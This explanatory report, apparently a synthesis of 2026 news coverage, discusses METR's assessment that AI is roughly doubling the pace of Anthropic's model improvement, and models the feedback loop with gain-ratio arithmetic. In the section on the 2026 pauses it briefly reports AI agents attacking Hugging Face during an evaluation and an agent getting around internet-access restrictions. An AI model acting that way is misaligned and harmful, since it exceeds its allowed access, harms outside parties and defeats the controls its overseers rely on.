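METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development. METR published its findings in November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI, including three models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

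METR estimates overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure METR considers uncertain. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted.

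Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The estimate also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that the trend had not changed apart from a single jump.

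Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

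Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the models improved only about twice as fast. METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence. Both figures could still be right if staff mostly save time on coding and then wait for experiments.

METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. In a separate review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed its early-warning threshold.

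### Does a twofold acceleration mean the loop sustains itself?

A twofold acceleration can occur with a gain ratio above or below 1. In the earlier example, developers contributed 0.1 per round without AI's help. With a ratio of 0.5, the gain per round rises toward 0.2, double the starting gain, but never exceeds it. With a ratio of 1, the gains are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on, so the gain doubles after one round and keeps rising.

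If the acceleration has already levelled off, METR's central estimates give a rough value for the ratio. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 1.2. The loop returns 0.8 for every 2 units of progress, a ratio of 0.4. This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, and both estimates rely on uncertain figures.

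The ratio would be higher if the acceleration is still growing. It could be, because models take over more tasks as they improve, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Several more rounds of data would help show whether it is, provided that researchers also knew how fast compute, staff and data had grown. The evidence so far shows a feedback effect, but not a self-sustaining one.

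### The 2026 pauses

The length of a round is uncertain even at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company's three latest unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. A full round may take longer than the month or two between models, because training one model may begin before the previous one is ready to help, and an improvement found late in one project may have to wait for a later model.

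Safety problems can make rounds longer. In August 2026, OpenAI began a two-week pause in RL training intended for deployment, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused further training of its most capable models with tools after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

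If a round normally takes eight weeks, adding a two-week pause makes each round 25% longer. At a gain ratio of 1.2, the gain per round would then take about 38 weeks to double instead of about 30. The pause slows the loop without making it less self-sustaining, unless the added safeguards also reduce how much of each model's research reaches its successor.
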